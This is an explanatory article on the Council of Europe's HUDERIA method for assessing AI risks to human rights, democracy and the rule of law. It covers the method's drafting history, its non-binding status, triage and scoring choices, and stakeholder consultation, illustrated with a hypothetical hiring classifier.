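# HUDERIA: the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems

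## What HUDERIA is, where it came from and what legal force it has

HUDERIA is guidance for working out how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and how to prevent or repair any harm. The name is short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment". The Council of Europe wrote it for public bodies and private companies, but neither is required to use it. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to it. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it.

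While developing HUDERIA, the Council of Europe also negotiated a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, called the Framework Convention for short. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The treaty is binding on states that ratify it, and its obligations include a baseline of risk management for AI systems. Much of HUDERIA's history concerns how closely to tie it to this treaty.

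Human rights impact assessment is older than HUDERIA. An organisation identifies the people whose rights a project could harm, judges how serious the harm would be, and changes its plans accordingly. The practice grew out of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Both expect companies to keep checking for harm across their whole chain of suppliers and customers for as long as an activity lasts.

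The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which collects the facts and determines how much further assessment a system needs; a stakeholder engagement process (SEP), which involves the people the system may affect; a risk and impact assessment, which examines possible harms in detail; and a mitigation plan, which covers prevention, remedies and later reviews. The HUDERIA Methodology describes these elements in general terms, and the HUDERIA Model contains the questions and lists that help people apply the Methodology.

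### From a hesitant outline to a treaty appendix

The Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which worked from 2019 to 2021, began the project. A sub-group of its Policy Development Group had the task of designing an assessment method, but was unsure that a new one was needed. In its draft of March 2021, the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), the sub-group wrote that a model should follow "if necessary at all". General human rights assessments and several AI assessments already existed, and a company that had to run two unaligned assessments would bear needless costs. The sub-group leaned towards guidance on combining the existing tools.

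The drafters found democracy and the rule of law particularly difficult to cover. An assessor can ask whether a system restricts someone's freedom of speech, but democracy also depends on institutions and habits that no list of norms captures. The drafters therefore used certain rights as proxies, including freedom of association, freedom to receive information and protection from discrimination. Serious damage to those rights would be treated as a warning about democracy.

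The sub-group was clearer about context. The same software can carry different risks in different uses, so an assessment has to start from the use. For example, an official could take a system that searches financial transactions for signs of money laundering and feed it ordinary transactions to uncover companies' business strategies. The sub-group was also firm that if an assessment found a high risk that nobody could mitigate immediately, the system should not be developed or used until someone could.

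The Policy Development Group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn the outline into a working proposal. The institute submitted its *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* in September 2021 and published it in February 2022. The proposal went well beyond an impact assessment. It made the assessment part of an assurance framework, a set of practices that a team could follow throughout an AI project to show that it had built its system responsibly, and it included a formula for scoring risks. In December 2021, CAHAI adopted its own final recommendations, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*.

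A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then took over the treaty and HUDERIA. Its members were the Council of Europe's 46 member states. Other governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups also attended, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), itself an observer. In May 2022, the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) set out the plan of the committee's staff, the Secretariat. COBRA would be a threshold test, with questions drawn partly from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. A system that seemed unlikely to pose significant risks would need no further assessment. For other systems, the core of the method would be an obligation to answer a set number of questions.

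Six weeks later, the Chair's first treaty text proposed making that plan legally binding. Article 11 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would have required each state to adopt an assessment methodology for public and private systems, modelled on the one in the treaty's appendix. Where the methodology showed a significant risk, Article 12 would have required states to oblige the system's providers and users to reduce it. Where the risk was unacceptable and no other remedy existed, Article 13 provided for a moratorium or ban. HUDERIA's results would therefore have helped determine who had legal duties and which systems could operate. The appendix itself still contained only the words "Under development".

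In January 2023, the civil liberties organisation Statewatch published a leaked confidential Council of Europe draft of the methodology, after the CAI had excluded civil society from the group drafting the treaty. Statewatch's accompanying article, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, wrongly describes the treaty's zero draft as limited to the public sector; Article 4 of that draft also covers private actors.

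The confidential draft has no date, but the Secretariat most likely finished it in October or the first days of November 2022. The committee's other papers show that in late September delegates had seen only an outline and were asking when the methodology would circulate, and that on 4 November the CAI's steering group examined a draft and ordered its distribution. In the leaked text, the methodology was still to go into an annex to the treaty, an idea the Chair dropped on 28 November.

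In this draft the Secretariat promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach to identifying risky systems. The draft listed sectors that included policing, courts, elections and human resources. A system would meet the threshold if people used its output in one of these sectors to shape laws, inform decisions affecting someone's rights, or do certain human tasks with similar effects. A tool that screens job applicants would probably have qualified, since human resources was on the list and a ranking informs a decision about a person. Governments still had considerable freedom to decide how to consult people and how to combine the seriousness, extent and likelihood of a harm into a level of risk.

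### Why HUDERIA left the treaty

At the CAI's meeting in September 2022, some delegations were already warning against burdening innovation and urging caution about which provisions to make binding, according to the minutes, the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023). Some, particularly from outside Europe, wanted a treaty that reflected more than a European point of view. Delegates also asked who would use HUDERIA and how authorities would supervise compliance.

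The steering group, called the Bureau, met in Venice on 4 November. The Council of Europe's *2nd Bureau Meeting* (2022) reports that the members agreed HUDERIA should be a separate document supporting the treaty. They proposed three tiers: a general duty in the treaty to assess risks, a non-binding methodology beneath it, and a practical model beneath that.

The Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, put the plan to the full committee in the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022). The paper proposed negotiating the treaty and HUDERIA separately because of their complexity and importance. Talks on the treaty were to end by 15 November 2023 and work on HUDERIA by the end of 2024. The paper also offered two ways to adopt the methodology. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member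 states, could issue it as a recommendation. That would carry political weight, but only among member states, and every revision would have to go back to the ministers. Alternatively, the CAI could adopt it alone, which would give it less authority but make it easier to revise. The CAI later chose the second option.

In January 2023 the committee endorsed a stand-alone, non-binding instrument, as the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an account by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that attended, reports that industry feared a clash with the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. It also reports that Slovakia objected that a mandatory tool for private companies would be problematic and might deter states. Several delegations complained that it was unclear who would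 carry out the assessments or how widely they would apply.

These objections alone do not explain why HUDERIA was left out of the treaty. The Bureau had reached its view two months before the January debate, and the Chair cited workload and procedure. But delegations had raised concerns about burdens and binding force in September, so the Bureau knew that a compulsory appendix would meet opposition.

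### What the adopted text loosened

The CAI adopted the Methodology on 28 November 2024. It largely keeps the structure of the leaked draft, including the first four steps. The draft's fifth step, repeated review, now accompanies the mitigation plan. The new text is more demanding in one respect, as users already consider at the COBRA stage whether a harm is reversible, as well as how serious, widespread and likely it is.

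The Council of Europe's confidential draft required a mitigation plan and required organisations to address every potential harm effectively. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) drops most of the mandatory language and presents the assessment and the plan as "possible steps". Users may change the order of the elements, apply only some of them, or choose another framework. The promise of a uniform approach is gone. All that remains of the old threshold is a prompt to consider whether a system operates close to decisions or actions that affect people.

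HUDERIA does not set a fixed sequence with its own thresholds, partly because the Methodology's second stated aim is compatibility with other frameworks. These include the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation that already follows one of these can use part of HUDERIA without starting again, which a fixed sequence would have made harder.

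### Legal status

The Methodology is stand-alone guidance with no legal effect, and nobody has to use it. The CAI also specified that it is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention. Lawyers sometimes use related documents to establish what a treaty's general words require, but this disclaimer makes it hard to argue that a state has broken the treaty because it, or a company under its jurisdiction, skipped a HUDERIA step.

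States that have joined the treaty may use HUDERIA in whole, in part or not at all, but they must still meet the treaty's obligations, including the baseline for risk management in Chapter V. A government could write HUDERIA into national law or a procurement contract, but the obligation to use it would then come from that law or contract.

The Model, which the CAI adopted on 5 November 2025, adds that HUDERIA is not a means of implementing the treaty and sets neither best practice nor minimum standards. Three years earlier, the Council of Europe's Chair had said the methodology's role was to help national authorities implement the future treaty's requirements.

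Sources differ on how far the member states' governments have endorsed the Model. According to the imprint of the Council of Europe's 2026 edition, the Committee of Ministers "approved" it on 25 February 2026. In the one-sentence decision of that date, published as the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the Ministers' Deputies, the diplomats who act for the ministers, "took note" of it. In ordinary diplomatic usage, that means acknowledging a text without endorsing its content. The decision's wording is the safer guide. Neither verb would make the Model binding, but "approved" suggests a political commitment that the decision does not contain.

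### Finished and unfinished parts

The CAI originally planned to finish the whole Model in 2025. When its mandate ended that year, it had completed only the resources for COBRA. The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over in 2026.

| Part | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA Methodology | The four elements in general terms | Adopted 28 November 2024 |
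| COBRA Resources A | Risk factors in the setting where the system will operate | Adopted 5 November 2025 |
| COBRA Resources B | Risk factors in design and development | Adopted 5 November 2025 |
| COBRA Resources C | Risk factors in deployment | Adopted 5 November 2025 |
| COBRA Resources E | Areas of concern for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Adopted 5 November 2025 |
| COBRA Resources F | Sectors, matched to those areas of concern | Adopted 5 November 2025 |
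| Further resources | Stakeholder engagement, roles and responsibilities, procurement, interoperability with other frameworks, templates | CDNET drafting in 2026 |

The CAI considered a Resource D and left it out, but did not rule out including it later. For anyone planning an assessment, it matters more that the guidance is uneven across the elements. The adopted resources give detailed help with the first element, but until CDNET's additions are ready, organisations have only the Methodology's general text on consulting people and deciding who in a project is responsible for what.

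### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

Calls for something firmer go back to CAHAI's time. Data & Society and ECNL, two non-profit organisations that wrote recommendations for the committee, welcomed its plan for a legally binding framework. In ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*, they argued that several jurisdictions were already proposing laws on human rights impact assessment, but that no truly accountable standard process existed. They wanted affected communities at the centre of the process, and a developer can more easily sideline those communities if it picks its own method.

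CAHAI's sub-group also thought that companies would compete on equal terms if regulators in every member state based their supervision on the same assessment. At present, two states could accept quite different assessments of the same hiring tool, one with interviews of rejected applicants and one without, and nobody could use HUDERIA as a legal ground for complaint.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiation documents and concluded that the concrete level of protection had fallen during the talks, including in the treaty's risk-based approach. Her criticism concerns the treaty, but HUDERIA's removal is consistent with it. In the zero draft, a shared methodology identified the systems that triggered legal duties. Without it, states have more freedom to decide which systems do.

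Defenders of voluntary guidance point first to the differences between countries. In January 2023, the Secretariat and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told the CAI that national authorities need room to choose because they know their own laws, institutions and social conditions. The negotiators also hoped to attract states with quite different legal systems, which was the concern behind Slovakia's warning about uptake. Many delegates had just attended a Japanese event at which speakers from Canada, the United States, the EU and elsewhere presented their own approaches to AI risk. A compulsory method could have duplicated or contradicted those approaches.

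Some of the arguments for a voluntary HUDERIA are weaker than they look. The Chair saw ease of revision as an advantage of adoption by the CAI, but it had earlier been the reason for putting HUDERIA in a treaty appendix, which states could amend separately from the main text. A treaty can also allow national discretion, since the leaked draft was meant for the treaty and still left many choices to governments. The risk of conflict with the EU AI Act is harder to dismiss, because a company subject to two binding methods could not ignore either of them. The concern about uptake is also harder to dismiss, because a strict method in a treaty that few states ratify may protect fewer people than a loose one in wide use. That argument depends, however, on organisations using HUDERIA.

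## Finding the risks and deciding how far to assess

An assessment normally begins with the context-based risk analysis, COBRA. A team first describes the system and the people it may affect, a step called preliminary scoping. The team then looks for risk factors, maps the harms that could follow and decides whether the system needs further assessment, which is called triage. Each step uses information from the one before, so something the team misses during scoping can distort the triage decision.

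In one of the Council of Europe's illustrations, a regional employment agency uses a classifier to filter and rank applicants for short-term public-sector contracts. A classifier is software that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. About 10,000 people apply each year. The other details are hypothetical: the agency trained the classifier on its own past hiring decisions, and its recruiters start at the top of the ranking and stop once they have filled the vacancies.

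### Preliminary scoping

The team can start from documents it already has, such as the business case or project charter, and fill the gaps with desk research. It records the system's purpose, main components and data, how far humans intervene, and whether anyone has already checked for bias. It also identifies the groups the system may affect, notes early concerns about their rights and sets out who is responsible for what. The Council of Europe recommends a team with both technical and non-technical expertise.

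The main decision at this point is what the assessment covers. The agency should describe not only the classifier's ranking but also how recruiters use it, because they habitually stop partway down the list, which turns a low rank into a rejection. It would list the recruiters, the public bodies that employ the successful candidates, and the applicants, with separate entries for groups such as disabled people and parents returning to work. If an outside supplier built the classifier, the agency also needs to know who can answer questions about the training data.

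The team leaves this step with a description of the system in use, a list of affected groups and a first division of responsibilities.

### Looking for risk factors

The team now checks for conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. Resource A covers the setting in which the system will operate, Resource B its design and development, and Resource C its deployment. Each lists open-ended questions with short explanations and some examples. The table gives shortened versions of three questions from each resource, with possible answers for the agency.

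| Resource | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Will the system have a high-impact function, whatever its sector? | Yes. The ranking influences who gets a public job. |
| A | How many people could it affect if it scales as well as possible? | About 10,000 a year. |
| A | Do the sector and the training data contain patterns of discrimination that the system could repeat? | Probably. The classifier learned from past hiring decisions. |
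| B | Are the data representative, accurate and suitable for the purpose? | Only partly. The agency knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have done. |
| B | Could the model's design lead to indirect discrimination? | Yes. A gap in a CV can stand in for parental leave or illness. |
| B | Do the performance measures go beyond overall accuracy? | Not yet. The agency has not compared error rates between groups. |
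| C | Do operators understand the system's limits well enough to intervene? | Only if the agency trains them. |
| C | How automated is the process? | Recruiters make the final choice, but rarely see low-ranked applicants. |
| C | How closely does the system inform decisions that affect people's rights? | Very closely. A low rank usually means rejection. |

The answers matter most when considered together. Past discrimination may have shaped the training data, the classifier can reproduce that discrimination through the CV gaps, and the recruiters are unlikely to notice because they seldom reach the bottom of the list. At this stage, the team records such conditions without scoring them.

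The Council of Europe's confidential draft also separated risk factors that a team can change from those in its surroundings. The agency can train its recruiters, for instance, but it cannot remove discrimination from the regional labour market. The changeable factors were meant to lead to better project governance, and the others to measures that limit the resulting harm. The adopted lists no longer make this distinction, though it would still help a team decide what to do with its answers.

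The Alan Turing Institute's earlier questionnaire, in the *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, had stricter consequences. A team that could not establish a legal basis for its system was instructed to stop, and a team that answered "unsure" had to find out before continuing. The adopted questions invite fuller answers, but a team can describe a serious problem and still continue.

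A questionnaire's results also depend on who fills it in. Mantelero (2024), a law professor in Turin, warns in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that respondents may confirm what they already believe and that the choice of questions can introduce bias. He therefore wants experts to adapt checklists to each case. For the agency, that would mean involving someone who knows employment discrimination law, because a developer may see a CV gap as just another useful predictor.

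### Mapping the possible harms

In the mapping step, the team uses its list of conditions to identify possible harms. It checks how close the system is to decisions or actions that affect people, picks out the relevant areas of concern and describes what could happen to each group. It also records benefits, partly because a system can distribute them unfairly.

Resource E describes 17 areas of concern, with examples of AI-related risks and potentially relevant legal provisions for each:

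1. dignity, and integrity of body and mind
2. liberty, security and freedom of movement
3. justice and its administration
4. privacy and personal data
5. equal treatment
6. freedom of conscience and religion
7. free expression and access to information
8. freedom to assemble and to form associations
9. property
10. education
11. culture, language, the arts and science
12. work and employment
13. health and social security
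14. children's rights
15. the environment
16. democracy
17. the rule of law

Resource F shows where to look first. It divides six broad sectors into 35 domains and matches each domain to some of the 17 areas. For public employment, which includes recruitment, the matches are areas 1, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 13.

At the agency, the clearest concerns are equality and access to work, since the classifier could rank some groups lower for reasons unrelated to the job. It could intrude on privacy by inferring illness or family circumstances from a CV. It could also undermine freedom of association if it learned to avoid trade unionists from past recruiters who did so. An unexplained rejection by a machine may offend an applicant's dignity, and losing a contract may leave someone dependent on social security.

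The entry is an incomplete starting point. For private employment, Resource F lists areas 2, 4, 5, 10 and 12, which adds education but omits dignity, association and social security. The Council of Europe gives no reason for the difference. Neither entry includes justice, although Resource E's description of that area covers public bodies whose decisions shape people's lives. The agency should add justice because rejected applicants may want to challenge the ranking.

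The Council of Europe's Methodology already omitted Resource D in 2024, and the Council's *Meeting Report* (2025), which records the adoption of the other five resources, does not mention it. None of these documents shows what Resource D would have contained.

### Rating a harm

The team then makes a first estimate of the severity and probability of each harm for each affected group. Severity combines scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people can return to their earlier position or an equivalent one).

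For example, the classifier might discriminate against parents returning to work. The scale of the harm would be considerable, because a rejected applicant loses both income and experience that would help with the next application. About 10,000 people a year go through the ranking, but the harm would fall mainly on one group, whose exposure the team examines more closely later. The harm would also be hard to reverse. The agency can correct a ranking, but a short-term contract may have ended before a complaint succeeds. The training data makes discrimination plausible, but the agency cannot estimate the probability until it tests the classifier.

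HUDERIA lets teams choose how to combine these ratings into a level of risk. They can use numbers, a matrix or written rules. The Council of Europe suggests that the method take account of both serious harms to a few people and less serious harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it emphasizes widespread and long-lasting effects.

### A formula that the Council of Europe did not adopt

The Turing Institute's 2021 proposal contained a complete scoring method, which the CAI did not carry over into HUDERIA. For each harm, a team would add three scores:

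**Risk index = scale + number of people affected + probability**

The institute called scale "gravity" and probability "likelihood". It combined gravity and the number of people affected to get severity. It did not score reversibility separately, because it left that for later discussion with affected people.

| Component | Scores |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1 minor or moderate; 2 serious; 3 critical; 4 catastrophic |
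| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000; 1 for up to 100,000; 1.5 for up to 1 million; 2 for more |
| Probability | 1 unlikely; 2 possible; 3 likely; 4 very likely |
| Resulting risk level | 5 or less: low; 5.5–6: moderate; 6.5–7.5: high; 8 or more: very high |

Suppose the agency judges that discrimination would do significant and lasting harm (a scale score of 3) and that it is possible (a probability score of 2). The formula counts everyone the system would affect over time. If most applicants are new each year, the total passes 10,000 in the second year, which scores 1. The risk index is therefore 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, or moderate. The institute's sample report gives discrimination the same three scores.

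Small differences in judgement change the result. If the team considers discrimination likely, the index rises to 7 (high). If it considers the harm serious but temporary, the index falls to 5 (low). If it assesses the same classifier but counts applicants over more than ten years, the total passes 100,000 and the index becomes 6.5 (high).

The institute recommended engaging comprehensively with affected people throughout the project when risks were high or very high. When risks were low or moderate, more targeted measures could be enough, provided that the team had consulted experts and stakeholders.

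### Why the choice of formula matters

Risk analysts commonly multiply severity by probability. The Turing Institute added them because it regarded its categories as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by a similar factor. Adding scores on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves.

The headcount bands fit this reasoning, because each band's upper limit is ten times the previous one. But nobody can check whether critical harm is worse than serious harm by the same factor as serious harm is worse than minor harm. The formula also contains a value judgement that users could easily miss. One extra point for scale counts as much as moving up two headcount bands, so making a harm one level graver raises the score as much as multiplying the number of people affected by a hundred.

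Mantelero criticises the proposal's weights, which let severity contribute up to six points and probability only four. The institute cited United Nations guidance that treats severity as the predominant factor in human rights risk, but did not explain the six-to-four ratio. Mantelero also objects to the fixed headcount bands. If a health system discriminated against everyone with a rare disease that only 5,000 people had, the harm would get the lowest score for people affected. Harm to a small group of disabled applicants at the agency would get the same score. These criticisms do not apply directly to the adopted Methodology, which has no formula, but they would apply to an assessment that used the proposal's formula.

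Mantelero's alternative is a matrix with four verbal levels, from low to very high, on each axis. Experts would adapt it to the case and assess each right separately. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which combinations count as high. Numbers make that decision easy to inspect. For example, the Turing Institute's text describes a serious, likely harm to no more than 10,000 people as high risk, but its formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

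The result depends heavily on the arithmetic, as a simpler example that is not part of HUDERIA shows. Suppose the agency scores severity and probability from 1 to 4 each and compares two harms.

| Possible harm | Severity | Probability | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of applicants' health records | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Errors in reading CVs that temporarily lower some applicants' ranks | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

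The harms tie under addition, but multiplication ranks the CV errors first. If the agency examines every harm that scores at least 5, the possible leak gets a fuller assessment under addition but not under multiplication. Multiplication poorly suits a team that wants to prioritize grave, irreversible harms, because a low probability can offset a high severity.

### Triage and the zero questions

At triage, the team chooses between three outcomes:

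- **Stop the assessment.** The system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or its possible impacts are insignificant or unlikely.
- **Abandon the system.** Its use would be incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so there is no point in assessing it further.
- **Continue.** The possible impacts are serious enough to justify further work, such as consultation, a detailed assessment and a mitigation plan.

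The team also considers whether the benefits of the system outweigh its risks. To help decide, it uses the zero questions to reconsider whether anyone should build or use the system at all. The agency would ask whether recruiters could sort applications just as well with a simple list of required qualifications, and what extra risk the classifier adds. It would ask whether the classifier finds capable workers or merely people who resemble earlier recruits, and whether it works equally well for different groups. It would also check that it has good enough data and enough staff to manage the risks, and consider misuse, such as an official using a low rank as evidence that an unemployed person is not trying to find work.

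On the assumptions made so far, the agency should continue the assessment, because discrimination is plausible and would be hard to reverse, and nobody has tested for it. If the simple list works as well as the classifier, the agency has good reason to drop the classifier, even though these facts do not show that the classifier is incompatible with human rights.

Triage is useful only if abandoning the system is a realistic option. ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) makes a similar point about moratoriums, which it considers legitimate only if the assessment that follows can really end in a ban. ECNL also wanted permanent bans on certain systems, including risk assessment tools in criminal justice. HUDERIA has no list of prohibited systems, so unless the law already bans a system, its own team or a public authority has to conclude that it should not be used.

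### How triage goes wrong

Triage usually comes before consultation and helps determine whether the team consults affected people, but those people may know about harms that the team has missed. A returning parent could tell the agency that its application form makes career breaks look like unemployment, but the agency may never hear this if it has already decided that the risk is low. The Turing Institute wanted experts and stakeholders to confirm even a low rating. HUDERIA has no such check, although a team can change the order and consult people earlier.

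The "stop" outcome is also worded too loosely. The Council of Europe allows a team to stop if the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely", which, read literally, means a catastrophic but improbable harm needs no further assessment. Under the Turing formula, a catastrophic, unlikely harm to more than a million people would score 7, which counts as high, and the team would have to confirm with experts and stakeholders that the probability was really low. A careful team should stop only when a harm's severity and probability together justify it.

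Comparing benefits and risks can also mislead, because the agency would receive the savings from faster hiring while rejected applicants would suffer the harm. Mantelero criticises a Dutch government assessment model for trading effectiveness against fundamental rights, since a system's success at its task does not in itself justify restricting a right. HUDERIA offers some protection because the team also considers separately whether the use is incompatible with human rights. The agency should not accept discrimination just because the classifier saves enough money.

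### Who sets the threshold

The most serious weakness of triage is that a project team may set the threshold for its own system. The Council of Europe leaves the choice of method to the authorities "or, where applicable, the AI project teams responsible for the system". A team that wants to launch on time could choose multiplication, a high cut-off or a generous definition of "unlikely", and so avoid the rest of the assessment. It could do this in good faith, because people who have worked on a system for months may underestimate its dangers. The Council of Europe's confidential draft left the formula to governments and bound them to the common test of significant risk, which the adopted text dropped.

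This flexibility leaves room for domestic law or policy to supply more detailed definitions, so a government can set thresholds that teams must follow. Triage also exists partly to spare low-risk systems an onerous assessment. For example, the agency should not have to interview applicants before it installs a spelling checker for its job advertisements. Mantelero's criticism of fixed matrices also supports some flexibility, because a scale that suits one use of AI may suit another badly.

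These arguments justify adapting the threshold to the system, but not leaving that decision to the project team. An independent expert or a regulator could also exempt the spelling checker from further assessment. The appeal to domestic law helps only in countries that have set a threshold. Elsewhere, the agency could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing its method before it rates any harms, recording its reasons and having someone outside the project approve the result. HUDERIA does not require any of these precautions.

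## Consulting those affected, assessing harms and planning remedies

After triage, the employment agency has a list of possible harms and a first estimate of how serious they are, drawn almost entirely from its own documents and staff. It now needs to consult applicants, examine each harm in detail and decide what to do about it.

### Stakeholder engagement in five steps

The stakeholder engagement process (SEP) begins with stakeholder analysis. The team compares the interests, rights and vulnerabilities of the groups it listed during scoping, and looks for groups it missed. The Council of Europe suggests including people who face a disproportionate risk, who are especially vulnerable to harm or who have little influence over the system. At the agency, recruiters can raise problems in meetings, but rejected applicants cannot. Suppose the team also finds that it missed a group, the 1,200 of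 the 10,000 yearly applicants who hold foreign diplomas.

Next, team members reflect on their own standpoint, including their education, social background and place in the organisation. If they all studied in the same country, they may never have wondered how the classifier treats a diploma from abroad. This step is useful only if it changes who takes part. The agency could, for example, bring in a discrimination lawyer and someone who advises immigrants on finding work.

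The team then sets objectives for the consultation. The agency might want to learn where foreign-diploma holders run into trouble and whether they object to software ranking them at all. It should also tell participants what they can still change and, if it has already signed a contract for the classifier, tell them so.

The choice of method depends on participants' needs and on practical limits such as time, money and internet access. The agency could interview about 20 rejected applicants, with interpreters where necessary, and hold separate meetings with disabled people, parents returning to work and trade unions. An online survey would be cheaper but would miss people who struggle with online forms. Applicants may also fear that criticism will hurt their next application, so an outside interviewer would help. The Council of Europe also recommends preparing people to take part, which here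 means explaining the ranking before asking what they think of it.

The last step is to carry out the consultation and document it. Suppose the agency's staff learn from the interviews that the application form lists only domestic qualifications, so people with foreign diplomas have to select "other". The staff, who had never filled in the form as applicants, now have a specific problem to investigate.

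### Whether to consult at all

HUDERIA does not require any of this. Public authorities or, where applicable, project teams decide whether to consult and how. One objection is that the people most at risk cannot insist on being heard. According to ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*, those most affected by AI systems are rarely present when developers make the important decisions, and developers typically consult them only after building the product.

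Even an elaborate process can leave out the people an AI system affects. In 2016, Allegheny County in the United States introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county had spent four years on a process that included competitive procurement, an ethical review and evaluations. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an analysis of the official documents, found that professionals had stood in for the affected families and that the process had filtered out objections to the basic idea of the tool before participation began.

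Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued in *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* that assessors should have a duty to involve marginalised groups and give them real power, such as a vote or a veto. They also wanted funding for civil society representatives. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) likewise called for meaningful engagement throughout the separate fundamental rights assessments under the EU AI Act.

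These demands go beyond HUDERIA's main reason for consultation, which is to improve the information available for the assessment. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that the aims of participation also included shifting decision-making power. The agency could learn a great deal from 20 interviews without giving applicants any say over whether it keeps the classifier.

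The main practical argument for discretion is that consultation takes time and resources. Kallina and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI practitioners who favoured public participation rarely saw it in their workplaces, often for this reason. Their own survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten of them found that commercial priorities, such as value to customers and legal compliance, drive most consultation. The researchers recruited 99 of the survey participants through a paid online panel, and the study covers companies, so it is only a rough guide to public agencies. Still, it suggests that organisations free to choose will mostly consult their customers.

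The Council of Europe's confidential draft left governments to settle the details of consultation but required some form of engagement for systems in the sensitive contexts it identified. This was reasonable, because a team that has little money or struggles to reach some groups has good reason to choose a modest method, but not to skip consultation on a system it already considers risky.

### Working out how each harm could happen

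In the full risk and impact assessment, the team first asks how each harm could occur and then uses the new evidence to reconsider its ratings.

The agency can now trace a likely sequence for applicants with foreign diplomas. The form records their qualifications as "other". Past recruiters seldom hired people in that category, perhaps because they did not recognise the diplomas. The classifier learned to rank such applications lower, and today's recruiters stop reading before they reach them. The agency could intervene by changing the form, the training data or the recruiters' habits.

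The team also looks for harms it missed earlier. For example, some interviewees might say they now leave their foreign degree off the form, which makes them look unqualified for jobs they could do.

To measure the problem, the agency could ask experienced recruiters to reread last year's applications without seeing the ranks. An error would be an application they would have shortlisted but the classifier placed below the cut-off, the point where recruiters normally stop reading. This test is imperfect because the recruiters may share the prejudices in the training data. A small sample would also make the estimated error rate imprecise. If they reread only 100 applications from foreign-diploma holders and found 15 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%.

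### Scope and exposure

Suppose the agency checks every application and gets these results:

| Applicants | Total | Wrongly ranked below the cut-off | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With foreign diplomas | 1,200 | 180 | 15% |
| All others | 8,800 | 440 | 5% |

Exposure is the share of a group that a system harms. Most of the harmed applicants, 440 people, are outside the foreign-diploma group, and a team that looked only at exposure might forget them. But members of the group are three times as likely to be harmed as other applicants, and they make up 12% of applicants but account for 29% of the errors. A team that looked only at the number of people affected would miss this pattern.

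The denominator also matters, because exposure counts everyone in the group, including applicants a careful recruiter would have rejected anyway. If only 400 of the foreign-diploma holders were suitable for the jobs, the classifier wrongly excluded 45% of the suitable ones. The agency should calculate both figures for each group.

Scope also includes effects that build up over time or across systems. If neighbouring agencies buy the same classifier, they may all reject the same person. A single agency's assessment would record only one rejection, although together the rejections could keep that person out of public employment altogether.

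### Reconsidering the other ratings

To assess scale, the team asks who would suffer most from the same error. A rejection may be a setback for one applicant but far more serious for another whose residence permit depends on having a job. Reversibility can also differ, because someone with savings and local contacts can recover more easily than a recent arrival.

The test changes the probability rating most. During COBRA, the agency knew only that discrimination was plausible. It now has evidence that the classifier disadvantages one group, and can expect this to continue unless something changes. Where evidence remains poor, Data & Society and ECNL recommend assuming the more severe impact. This would discourage teams from treating a lack of data as reassuring, though it could also lead them to spend money on harms that turn out to be minor.

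Numbers are less helpful for assessing impacts on democracy and the rule of law, partly because a benchmark for democracy is hard to define, as Mantelero notes. The agency can still ask concrete questions, such as whether a rejected applicant could get reasons for the decision and challenge it before an independent body.

### The mitigation plan

The team next considers how the harms connect and which to address first. It considers severity and probability when setting the order, and a harm may need quick action if delay would make it harder to reverse. The agency should therefore deal with live vacancies before those it has already filled. It must also check its legal obligations, since a plan cannot make unlawful discrimination acceptable.

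For each harm, the team can use what the Council of Europe calls the mitigation hierarchy, which runs from the most to the least preferred kind of response:

| Level | Aim | Possible measure at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prevent the harm from the outset | Recruiters read all applications with foreign diplomas themselves, without a ranking. |
| Mitigate | Make the harm smaller or less likely | The agency adds foreign qualifications to the form and retrains the classifier to recognise equivalents. |
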